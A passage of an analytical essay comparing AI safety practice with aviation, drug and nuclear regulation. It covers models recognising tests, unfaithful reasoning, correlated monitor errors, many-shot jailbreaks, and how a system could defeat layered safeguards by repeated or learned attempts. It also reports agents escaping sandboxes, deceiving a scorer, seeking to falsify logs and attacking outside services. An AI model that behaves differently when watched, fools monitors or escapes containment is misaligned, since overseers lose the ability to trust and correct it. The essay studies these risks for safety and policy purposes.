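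News stories usually contain too little technical detail for another developer to avoid the same mistake. The editors have tried to get explanations from the companies involved, but only 48 of the 962 incidents had any official response. Large technology companies often gave no formal response even when they had both built and operated the system.

One exception shows what a formal investigation can add. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The NTSB investigated because this was a transport accident. It found that the car had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her, partly because its designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. A researcher later used the published reports to identify 24 sources of risk, which would not have been possible from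 a newspaper story about the crash.

The database also omits incidents that journalists never hear about. California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 losses of control, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. If so, a database built from the news would have missed about two-thirds of them. Pilots report their near misses to NASA partly because doing so protects them from punishment, whereas an AI company that publicises a near miss mostly gets bad press and perhaps a lawsuit.

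### When a model recognises the test

Poor investigations would matter less if developers could trust their tests as drug regulators can trust clinical trials. Researchers running a drug trial may have to conceal from patients and doctors who is receiving the drug, but the drug itself can't detect the trial. An AI model, however, may recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

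Regulators have faced a similar problem with cars. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run their pollution controls properly only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring exhaust during ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, but an AI developer could produce a model that behaves this way without intending to or knowing it.

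Suppose a model passes 3,000 independent tests without doing anything dangerous. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. But if the model recognised 90% of the tests as tests and would always behave well in those, only the other 300 provide any evidence, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. If it recognised all of them, they provide no evidence of how it behaves in situations it treats as real. The tests it fails to recognise may also be the ones that matter least, because elaborate scenarios about serious wrongdoing tend to look the most artificial.

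Models are fairly good at recognising tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. If one of each were picked at random, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

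In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to consult written rules against deception before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 situations unlike those in the training and counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

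A drug company would welcome a result like that, but the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they were probably being tested. The researchers edited the reasoning to add or remove such statements, then let the models continue. Adding them reduced covert actions, and removing them increased covert actions. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

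By early 2026, signs that models knew they were being tested had begun to keep testers from reaching conclusions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its published account of the model's abilities and risks, reports that Apollo Research found no new serious misalignment in early testing. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment, because it didn't think it could learn much without substantial further work.

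Keeping the questions secret wouldn't solve this, because a model can recognise a test from its style without having seen the questions. Secrecy does stop developers from training on the questions. In a simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), it also brought most test scores closer to users' actual satisfaction, though it made a few less accurate.

Models don't always behave better when they know they are being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were in a test, and a mistaken idea about its scoring was one of their main reasons for attacking. A model may also take risks because it thinks its target is simulated. Testers therefore can't correct their results simply by assuming that a model will behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

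### Reading a model's reasoning

Investigators might get around this problem if they could see why a model acted as it did. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and the Hugging Face investigators relied heavily on these notes. They could quote agents planning to deceive the scorer and remarking that their thoughts might not be logged. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying the record of their actions, but they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning.

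A model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

Developers can also make the reasoning less reliable. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but often stopped writing about it. Most developers now try not to train on the reasoning, but in 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a mistake had exposed some models' reasoning to the reward system in a small part of their training. The wording of the reasoning can also drift from ordinary English. Wijk and colleagues found the agents' notes hard to interpret without much context.

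Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model as it runs, to try to avoid relying on what it writes. One of their simpler tools is a probe, a small program trained on examples to recognise the internal pattern that accompanies, say, deception. OpenAI now uses probes as the first layer of its monitoring. Researchers can also strengthen or suppress a pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes, which is better evidence that the pattern causes the behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved somewhat more often. In 2026 the company described a way of translating internal activity into sentences, which suggested that its models more often suspected they were being tested than their written output showed.

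This is real progress, but it is still weaker evidence than a fatigue crack found under a microscope. A crack is a physical trace that any competent metallurgist can examine, and engineers have a well-tested theory of how repeated loads produce it. Researchers have no comparable theory of how a pattern of numbers produces a decision to deceive. A probe may detect something that tends to accompany deception rather than deception itself, and the translated sentences can contain invented details. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers tried to trace a model's internal steps from question to answer and got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts.

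### Running a failure again

AI investigators can often run a model again from just before it went wrong, change one thing and repeat the experiment thousands of times. This gives them a great advantage over the Comet investigators, who had to reason about fatigue from the service lives of three aircraft. Suppose an agent attacks an outside system in 20 of 1,000 runs when its task is impossible, and in 2 of 1,000 when the task is solvable. A gap that large would arise by chance only about once in 8,000 experiments, so the investigators would have strong evidence of one cause without understanding how the model works internally.

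OpenAI has done something like this. After the attack, it ran the cyber test with the instructions and software that it uses for its public coding product. In early experiments, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also ran the records of the July attack through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they would have breached Hugging Face.

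The second result is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI built the monitors after it knew what had happened. The 15-minute alert in September is better evidence, since nobody had seen that escape beforehand. The first result is more useful, but it measures only how often a model misbehaves under particular instructions. To find out why the model was inclined to misbehave, researchers would have to train comparable models with and without the suspected rewards, which could be extremely expensive for a frontier model.

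Some failures are also hard to recreate. The July attack depended on hundreds of agents exchanging messages over several days, and OpenAI couldn't supply the exact time of each action. Repeating it would require the main model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. Each rerun is also a test, and a model that recognises it as one may not repeat its original behaviour.

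## Do AI safeguards fail independently of one another?

A developer that can't fully trust any one test or safeguard can use several and hope that each catches what the others miss. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) applies the nuclear term "defence in depth" to four layers of OpenAI's safeguards: training models to behave well, running them in sandboxes (environments that limit what they can reach), blocking harmful requests and actions, and monitoring what the models do. Developers also guard the weights against theft and depend on the rest of society to limit any harm that gets past them. These safeguards match the five levels used in nuclear power only roughly.

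| Nuclear level | Nearest AI safeguard | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent departures from normal operation | Training for good behaviour | Engineers can inspect a pump, but can't yet confirm what a model has learned |
| 2. Detect and control departures | Monitoring of reasoning and actions | The monitor is often another AI model |
| 3. Prevent damage to the core | Refusals, filters and emergency stops | Refusals depend on the same training as level 1 |
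| 4. Limit the consequences of core damage | Sandboxes, limits on access, security of the weights | A thief who copies the weights also escapes the developer's monitoring and filters |
| 5. Limit harm from a release | Software repairs, public health measures, policing | No single authority plans or rehearses the response |

A reactor's containment building is in place whenever the reactor runs, but AI developers rely on different safeguards at different times. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. Later it gives the model wider access so that people can use it, and relies more on the model's training. So fewer strong safeguards protect people at any one time than the full list suggests.

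Developers also switch off layers of safeguards. OpenAI had disabled its cyber-misuse filters for the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that its monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools at the time. A reactor's licence limits how long the plant may run with a backup out of service, but no regulator sets a similar limit for AI developers.

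### What the layers have in common

The methods developers use to train models to behave well could fail for the same reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven methods against seven conditions that might make them fail. The conditions include a sudden jump in capability, a model that pretends early in training to share its developers' goals, AI systems that collude, and good behaviour that doesn't carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai worked through each combination using published research and their own reasoning, but ran no experiments.

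Three of the methods are cheap and fit the way companies already build models: training on human ratings, on ratings from another AI, or on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai think five of the seven conditions could cause training on human ratings to fail. The same five could cause the other two methods to fail, and those methods have the further weakness that AI systems might collude. On this analysis, adding either method to human ratings wouldn't protect a developer against anything new.

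Other combinations look better. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a deceptive model. In representation engineering, researchers alter the internal patterns associated with traits such as dishonesty. A deceptive model might defeat this second technique, but collusion between models wouldn't. Dung and Mai recommend more work on using the two together, though a model's good behaviour might still not carry over to new situations. They know of no frontier model trained by debate. They also like a proposal called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It avoids most of the seven conditions but would probably be less capable, so competing companies have little reason to build it.

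Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. They identify conditions in which two methods could both fail, but don't estimate how likely those conditions are or how often both methods would fail together. All seven methods belong mainly to level 1, and they left out monitoring and limits on access, which could still work when training fails.

AI monitors may not fail independently of the models they watch. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system in which probes screen a model's internal activity, an AI reviewer reads whatever they flag, and an AI investigator examines the suspicious cases. For frontier training runs and coding agents inside the company, OpenAI skips the probes and sends everything to the AI reviewer. This is more thorough, but it means one language model judges another and a third checks the verdict. If all three learned from similar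 data in similar ways, they may overlook the same things.

OpenAI expects models soon to do most of its security work, including defending against other models. This makes sense because people can't read billions of agent runs, and AI defenders should improve as AI attackers do. But a fault shared by one family of models could then affect the model doing a task, the model monitoring it and the security of its sandbox. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. They probably become harder to contain too, so an increase in capability could weaken both monitoring and containment.

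The same managers, working to the same deadline, may also be responsible for every layer. OpenAI's training guidelines address this by having another member of staff write a dissenting report on each safety argument, according to 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. They also let any one of the senior reviewers, who include research leaders, the head of safety and the chief scientist, stop a training run. But these reviewers all work for the company that wants the model, just as the people who assessed the 737 MAX for the FAA worked for Boeing. A rival's release would put pressure on all the reviewers at once.

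### How often different models make the same mistakes

A developer could use another company's model as the monitor, but how much that helps depends on how similar the two models' mistakes are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. On another set of questions, given to 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Two models from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often on the first set and 7 on the second. More accurate models agreed more often even when different companies had made them.

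Models evidently share misconceptions. But a monitor mostly gives a yes-or-no answer, so the relevant measure is how often two monitors are wrong about the same case. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides a better measure of this. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. Each model was wrong on between 28% and 36% of the pairs. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were unrelated.

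The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Kohli used a standard formula to work out how many unrelated judges would be as informative as his nine:

9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Adding more similar models could never raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8, which suggests that a human reviewer may add more to a panel than another model does.

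Suppose that two monitors each miss 1 attack in 100, and that their misses are correlated to the same degree. The chance that both miss an attack is

0.01² + (0.391 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.004

or about 1 in 250. That is 40 times worse than the 1 in 10,000 that a developer would get by assuming independence, but still 2.5 times better than one monitor alone.

The figure for safety monitors could be quite different. People often disagreed about Kohli's sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings, although he found that difficulty explained little of the panel's poor performance. Correlations also vary between tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average of 0.77 for three leading models' forecasts on 568 questions, but a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports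 0.59 for rough numerical estimates and found that models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than others. None of these studies tested whether monitors miss the same dangerous actions.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) agrees with Kim and colleagues that more capable models make more similar mistakes. More capable monitors might still miss fewer attacks overall, because each makes fewer mistakes, but adding a second one would help less.

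### Safeguards against a system that works around them

Reactor engineers can treat most causes of failure, such as floods, as chance events. But a capable AI system pursuing a goal that its safeguards block might deliberately look for their weakest point. A failure rate measured in ordinary use is a poor guide to how well the safeguards would work in that case.

Such a system can also try many times. If the safeguards together miss 1 attempt in 10,000, the chance that at least one of 10,000 attempts gets through is

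1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63

An AI agent can choose how often to try an action, whereas a power station has no control over how often the grid fails. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that persistent models have more opportunities to do something unwanted.

Layered safeguards protect even less if the system can learn from its attempts. Suppose two unrelated safeguards each stop 99 attempts in 100. Getting past both by luck would take about 10,000 attempts on average. A system that could work on one safeguard at a time, and remember what succeeded, would need about 100 attempts for each, so the attempts would add up to about 200 instead of multiplying to 10,000.

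Developers can prevent much of this by stopping a system the first time they catch it. If a monitor catches 99 attempts in 100, a system stopped the first time it is caught has only about a 1 in 100 chance of getting any attempt past the monitor. But someone has to act on the alarm, which OpenAI's staff failed to do before the Hugging Face attack.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends defence in depth for AI but says it is probably not enough alone, because the approach concentrates on accidents. Nuclear regulators deal with sabotage separately. The NRC specifies the kind of attackers a plant's guards must be able to defeat, and tests the guards with mock attacks. OpenAI similarly has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its sandboxes. Such tests are more relevant evidence than a failure rate from normal use, but they can't show what a more capable model could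 do, and a model might hide its abilities by not trying its hardest.

### Making the layers more independent

Safeguards can be useful without being fully independent. OpenAI's monitoring still caught the model that escaped in September, because the mistake in the network settings didn't affect the monitor.

Engineers can make safeguards more likely to fail independently. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, recommends safeguards that measure different things, use different technology or have different power supplies. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has designed its network controls so that breaking into one service shouldn't be enough to get out. It can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, using a control that doesn't rely on each research project's own shutdown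 mechanism. Withholding internet access protects people without anyone having to judge a model's intentions, but it is much less practical once customers want the model to work online.

Monitors from different companies could help more than the correlations suggest, depending on how a developer combines them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly and a majority vote of all 15 only 84.3%, but for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A majority vote ignores an alarm raised by only one monitor, so a developer could instead investigate whenever any monitor raises an alarm. If the same pattern held for attacks, the share missed would fall from 9.5% with the best monitor to 1.6% with all 15. False alarms would increase, however. If each monitor wrongly flagged 1% of harmless runs, staff might have to check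 as many as 15% of them.

Outside evaluators don't share the developer's deadline. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. These evaluators should judge more independently than OpenAI's staff, but much of their evidence will come from OpenAI's systems, so a log falsified by an agent could mislead both groups.

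### What a nuclear regulator would want to see

Nuclear regulators have faced a similar problem with software. Since the 1990s, the NRC has expected companies that use computers to run a reactor's safety systems to work through the plant's design-basis accidents on the assumption that one software fault has disabled every copy. If the plant couldn't cope, they normally need another way of doing the same job that the fault is unlikely to affect.

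An AI developer could do the same by assuming that its model is deceptive, or that all its AI monitors share a blind spot, and showing which layers would still work. It would also need to measure how often layers fail together. OpenAI already has its AI reviewer check a random 5% of the activity that its probes don't flag, which reveals some of what the probes miss. To detect failures that both miss, testers would have to plant examples they know to be dangerous. By the rule of three, showing that the two together miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 varied examples with no joint misses, and the result would apply only to attacks like the planted ones.

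Developers could present this evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, compare the safety cases proposed for frontier AI with those in older industries and find that the AI cases leave out much of the established method. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains of defence in depth that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". One developer asserts in its framework that if an attacker gets through one layer, the others will remain effective. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives that framework 10% for proving that its safeguards are sufficient, because the framework offers no specific reason to believe that they are.

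OpenAI does not appear to have published the evidence either. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. It has published guidance on writing a safety case, but not a completed one that outsiders could check. The guidance covers only reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. It doesn't cover models that staff or the public already use, which have wider access and depend more heavily on their training.

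## Do AI designs stay stable long enough to learn from?

A completed safety case would cover only the model it described, and the developer might replace that model within months. Aviation regulators can rely on decades of service experience partly because manufacturers change airliner designs slowly, a pattern Downer calls design stability. If AI models change too much between releases, a developer could investigate every failure properly and still release a successor with unfamiliar faults.

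### How quickly developers replace their models

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. GPT-4 led it for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the lead had changed hands 17 times, and the median leader had held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. After GPT-4, OpenAI's o1 held the lead longest, for just over three months.

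One developer's releases show how fast its designs change better than changes in the lead do, because a model that loses the lead may stay in use, and two rivals can trade places without either changing its methods. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November and, according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Testers were using GPT-5.6 Sol by July 2026, and in early September Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, published results for GPT-6 Astra, making at least five models in about 13 months. By comparison, the FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967 and the newest version almost 59 years later, and a single airliner often flies for 20 or 30 years.

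Design stability depends on how much changes between releases, and frequent releases can each bring small changes. Astra scored only 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's index. A developer that releases a model every few months probably changes less each time than one that waits two years, so frequent releases can help keep designs stable.

But a fast pace leaves little time to discover harms that emerge slowly. The FDA has typically acted on a drug's safety problems about four years after approval. The median leader on Epoch's index stays first for seven weeks, and at that rate about 30 models would lead the index in four years. OpenAI took up to 54 days, slightly longer than seven weeks, to discover that its agent had broken into Australia's Medicare portal.

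### What a billion conversations can show

AI developers can make up for some of the lost time because so many people use their models. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. Suppose that a service has 1.2 billion, and each of them holds one conversation a week. By the rule of three, a week without a particular failure would put its rate below

3 ÷ 1,200,000,000 = 0.0000000025

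or 2.5 per billion conversations, with 95% confidence. This service would have about 30 times as many conversations in a week as the world's airlines had flights in 2024.

At that scale, frequent faults appear almost at once, but the rarest could easily outlast several models.

| True failure rate | Expected failures in a week | Chance of at least one in seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million conversations | 1,200 | Practically certain |
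| 1 in a billion | 1.2 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.12 | 57% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.012 | 8% |

A failure in the last row would happen about once every 19 months. People could tolerate that rate for wrong answers, but not for failures that could start a pandemic.

These figures also assume that somebody notices every failure. If people notice and report only 1 in 1,000, up to 3,000 failures could occur in a week without a single report, and the limit rises from 2.5 per billion to 2.5 per million. Users can easily tell when a chatbot flatters them absurdly, but they are much less likely to spot wrong medical advice that sounds plausible, or a security hole in a program it wrote for them. Companies that build products on AI models often don't look for failures. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites a survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of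 small firms, actively monitored their working AI systems for errors and misuse.

Most conversations also provide little evidence about the most dangerous uses. If 1 in a million were a serious attempt to get help with a biological weapon, there would be 1,200 attempts a week. A week in which none succeeded would show only that fewer than 1 attempt in 400 succeeds, and more harmless conversations wouldn't lower that limit.

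People also can't learn from an old model about abilities that only its successor has. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic described an attack called many-shot jailbreaking. The attacker fills a prompt with invented exchanges in which an AI assistant answers harmful questions, then adds a real harmful question at the end. A handful of exchanges had little effect, but a few hundred often led the model to answer. In early 2023, most models could read only about as much text at once as a long essay, so hundreds of exchanges wouldn't have fitted. Developers created the weakness when they enabled models to read much longer documents.

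Even a small chance of such a surprise can outweigh an excellent record. Suppose that the old model's failure rate is below 2.5 per billion, but that there is a 1% chance that the new model has a fault affecting 1 conversation in 1,000. The expected failure rate from that possibility alone is

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

or 1 in 100,000, which is 4,000 times the old limit. More conversations with the old model wouldn't reduce it, just as more flights by earlier 737s would have revealed nothing about MCAS.

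### What stays the same and what changes

One reason to expect lessons to carry over is that the basic design of language models has changed little. Nearly all use a version of the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and developers still train them in broadly the same way. Some results are also predictable. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it accurately forecast the model's final score on the main measure of training progress, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

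Faults also persist across successive models, which have invented facts, broken their rules when users found the right wording, and exploited loopholes to score well on tests. Different companies' models can share a weakness. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that made small public models obey harmful requests. The same strings often worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though hardly ever on Claude 2. Persistent faults are bad for users, but they give researchers several generations of models to study and try to repair.

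Lessons from older models may not apply to newer ones, because capabilities, tools and the length of time models work unsupervised all keep changing. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's average performance, but that is easier to predict than any particular behaviour. For example, earlier models had done worse on one reasoning test as they got bigger, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

A familiar fault can also do more damage when a model has new tools. When people mostly used chatbots to answer questions, a model that cheated on a task produced a bad answer. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were cheating too, but they had tools and days to work unsupervised, so their cheating led to a break-in. Developers had known for years that models exploit loopholes, but they couldn't infer from that how much harm the fault could do once agents had those tools.

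### Do safety fixes carry over?

A developer can reuse a fix outside the model, such as a filter or a network restriction, with the next model, but it has to check that a more capable model can't get around the fix. If the developer corrected the old model through training, it can reuse the same examples and rewards on the new one, but it can't assume they will have the same effect.

ChatGPT's flattery is an encouraging case of a developer using a lesson from one model to improve the next. After OpenAI withdrew a flattering update in April 2025, it added tests for flattery to its checks before release. When it launched GPT-5 that August, it reported that early measurements showed 69% less flattery than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less among paying ones. These are the company's own figures, and they concern a fault that millions of people could see.

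Other faults have got worse. In OpenAI's tests with questions about public figures, o1 made up answers 16% of the time, and its more capable successor, o3, did so 33% of the time. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, both correct and false.

A model's behavior can also change when its developer updates it under the same name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models. GPT-4 answered 21% of them directly in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. With only 100 questions, the rise for GPT-3.5 could be chance, but the fall for GPT-4 almost certainly wasn't. A well-known jailbreak worked on GPT-4 78% of the time in March and 31% in June, but it still worked on GPT-3.5 96% of the time in June. A developer can therefore make one model much more resistant to a jailbreak while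 another remains almost as vulnerable as before.

A customer that adapts a model to its own business could weaken a safety fix without noticing. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues further trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary set of harmless instructions, and the share of harmful requests it obeyed rose from about 5% to about 30%.

Test results carry over from one model to the next even less reliably than fixes do. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in wording shifted leading models' refusal rates for harmful requests by 5 to 20%. If one model's results depend that much on wording, they are a weak guide to what its successor will do. The successor may also recognise more of the tests as tests, so a higher score could reflect that recognition rather than safer behaviour.

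An AI developer can carry lessons from one model to the next as examples, safeguards and tests, but it has to rerun the tests on each model. Aviation engineers can carry over more, because when Boeing reuses a part, it already knows how strong the part is.

### How the FDA handles software that changes

The FDA regulates some medical software as a device, and it has had to decide how to handle products retrained after approval. A company can submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the company uses the plan to describe the changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Congress wrote these plans into law in 2022, and the FDA issued its current guidance on them in August 2025.

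Suppose a company sells software that checks photographs of skin for signs of cancer, and wants to make it work with new phone cameras. Its plan would describe that change, set the accuracy the retrained software must reach, and require a test on images not used in training, generally from different clinics. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the change without applying again. The plan can even cover software that retrains itself. If the new version misses its accuracy target, or the company wants the software to diagnose another disease as well, the company will probably need a new application. Selling a version that departs from the plan can be illegal.

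The rules also limit gradual drift. Companies can get many devices cleared by showing that they are similar enough to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, a company must make the comparison with the version the FDA reviewed before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, many small differences could add up. If a regulator compared each version only with the one before, and allowed failures to increase by a tenth each time, the failure rate after ten versions could be

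1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

times the original. A rule like this would suit AI models, which developers usually compare with the previous release.

These plans depend on companies watching what happens after a change, and few seem ready to do so. Williams and Scurrell cite a 2026 study that found surveillance plans for only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools.

### How aviation regulators handle machine learning

Engineers can't trace requirements through a neural network the way DO-178C demands, because nobody can identify the weights that implement a particular requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) adds that language models generate text partly at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. Developers can turn off this randomness, so tracing requirements is the harder problem.

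The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing another approach, which it describes in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026). Applicants declare the conditions in which the AI system will operate, then provide evidence that its training data represent those conditions and that it performs reliably throughout them. They also control changes to the system and monitor it in use. EASA warns that such systems may be sensitive to model updates, so a certificate for one version wouldn't automatically cover the next.

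EASA published its first set of detailed proposals in November 2025, but they leave out most of what makes frontier models difficult. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they cover systems that learn from labelled examples or find patterns in data, and that reinforcement learning and generative AI, which includes chatbots, would come later. In June 2026 EASA released draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with no person present. An earlier edition of the guidance had left large language models for later, and in September EASA was still planning to discuss them with the industry.

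The approach works best for small networks with a narrow job. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) studied simplified versions of a system that tells pilots how to avoid another aircraft. Engineers had already calculated the best instruction for each situation, but the full table needed far more memory than an aircraft's computer has. The researchers trained a small network to reproduce the table and checked its answer for every entry. The network got at least 97% right. They stored the correct answers for the rest in a short list, which the computer checks first, so the combined system matched the whole table.

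With a check like this, engineers hardly need a stable design, because if they retrain the network they can check every entry again before anyone flies with it. Nobody could do the same for a chatbot. Even if every prompt were exactly 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there would be 10^400 possible prompts. The researchers also had a table of correct answers to check against, and no such table exists for everything people ask a chatbot.

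### Could these rules cover a general-purpose model?

The FDA's plans could work when a company uses a general-purpose model for one medical task. The company could define success, keep using a fixed version of the model, and test any replacement on that task. It would depend on the model's developer to keep the old version available until the replacement passed.

Covering the model itself would be much harder. The FDA expects a company to list specific changes and the evidence that would justify each one. A frontier developer can list changes to its training, but often doesn't know which new abilities will result. It also can't set pass marks for every use, because customers keep inventing new uses. A plan could reasonably cover limited updates, such as more recent information or a better filter, if the developer checked for side effects. It would make less sense for a new model that can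 use more tools or work alone for longer.

Aviation has a useful rule for deciding when old evidence still counts. According to Zietsman's summary, DO-330, a standard for the software tools used to build and check aircraft software, distinguishes three situations. If nothing has changed, the old approval stands. If only the tool's surroundings have changed, the applicant must show that the new surroundings are equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must analyse the effects and renew the evidence that no longer applies. Zietsman uses this as a model for the written instructions that govern AI systems, as part of his own framework, which he is promoting, but the rule would also make sense for the systems themselves. An old model with new internet access would belong in the second group, and a newly trained model in the third.

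The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, so old evidence would lapse unless the developer could show that it still applied. This is much easier to show for ordinary software, because an engineer can list the changed lines of code and trace what depends on them. Training a new model can change every weight at once, and researchers can't yet trace how those changes affect its behaviour.

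Levy and Perl propose that regulators set an acceptable failure rate and define the inputs to which it applies. Testers would then estimate the model's failure rate statistically, without access to the model's weights. They could repeat the tests on every new version, which makes the method suitable for models that change often. But the method covers only accidental failures within the defined inputs, so it wouldn't show how a model responds to deliberate attacks or uses an ability the regulator hadn't anticipated.

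A new model with new abilities would therefore still need a full review. If that review took about a year, as the FDA's standard drug reviews do, OpenAI at its recent pace would have about four newer models ready by the time the review ended. Developers would have to release major models less often, or reviewers would have to work much faster than the FDA.

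## What AI proposals take from the three industries

Proposals to regulate frontier AI like aircraft, drugs or reactors usually copy only part of the older system, and sometimes leave out a part that system depends on. They also differ over when a company should need permission and who should grant it.

### Outside tests and the power to block a release

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He proposed regulating AI much as the FAA regulates aviation. Outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that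 posed an unacceptable risk. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this proposal with one OpenAI had published eight days earlier, under which the evaluator could not block anything.

An airliner may not carry passengers until the FAA has approved its design. Anthropic's (2026) framework, which accompanied Amodei's essay, doesn't expressly require developers to wait for approval. An agency could intervene if a developer skipped a required step, or if its own assessment or an outside evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe. This is closer to the American drug law of 1938, though even that law gave the FDA 60 days to object before sales began. Developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, and evaluators would review the latest one. At the recent pace, three or four models could take and lose the lead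 on Epoch's index between two reports.

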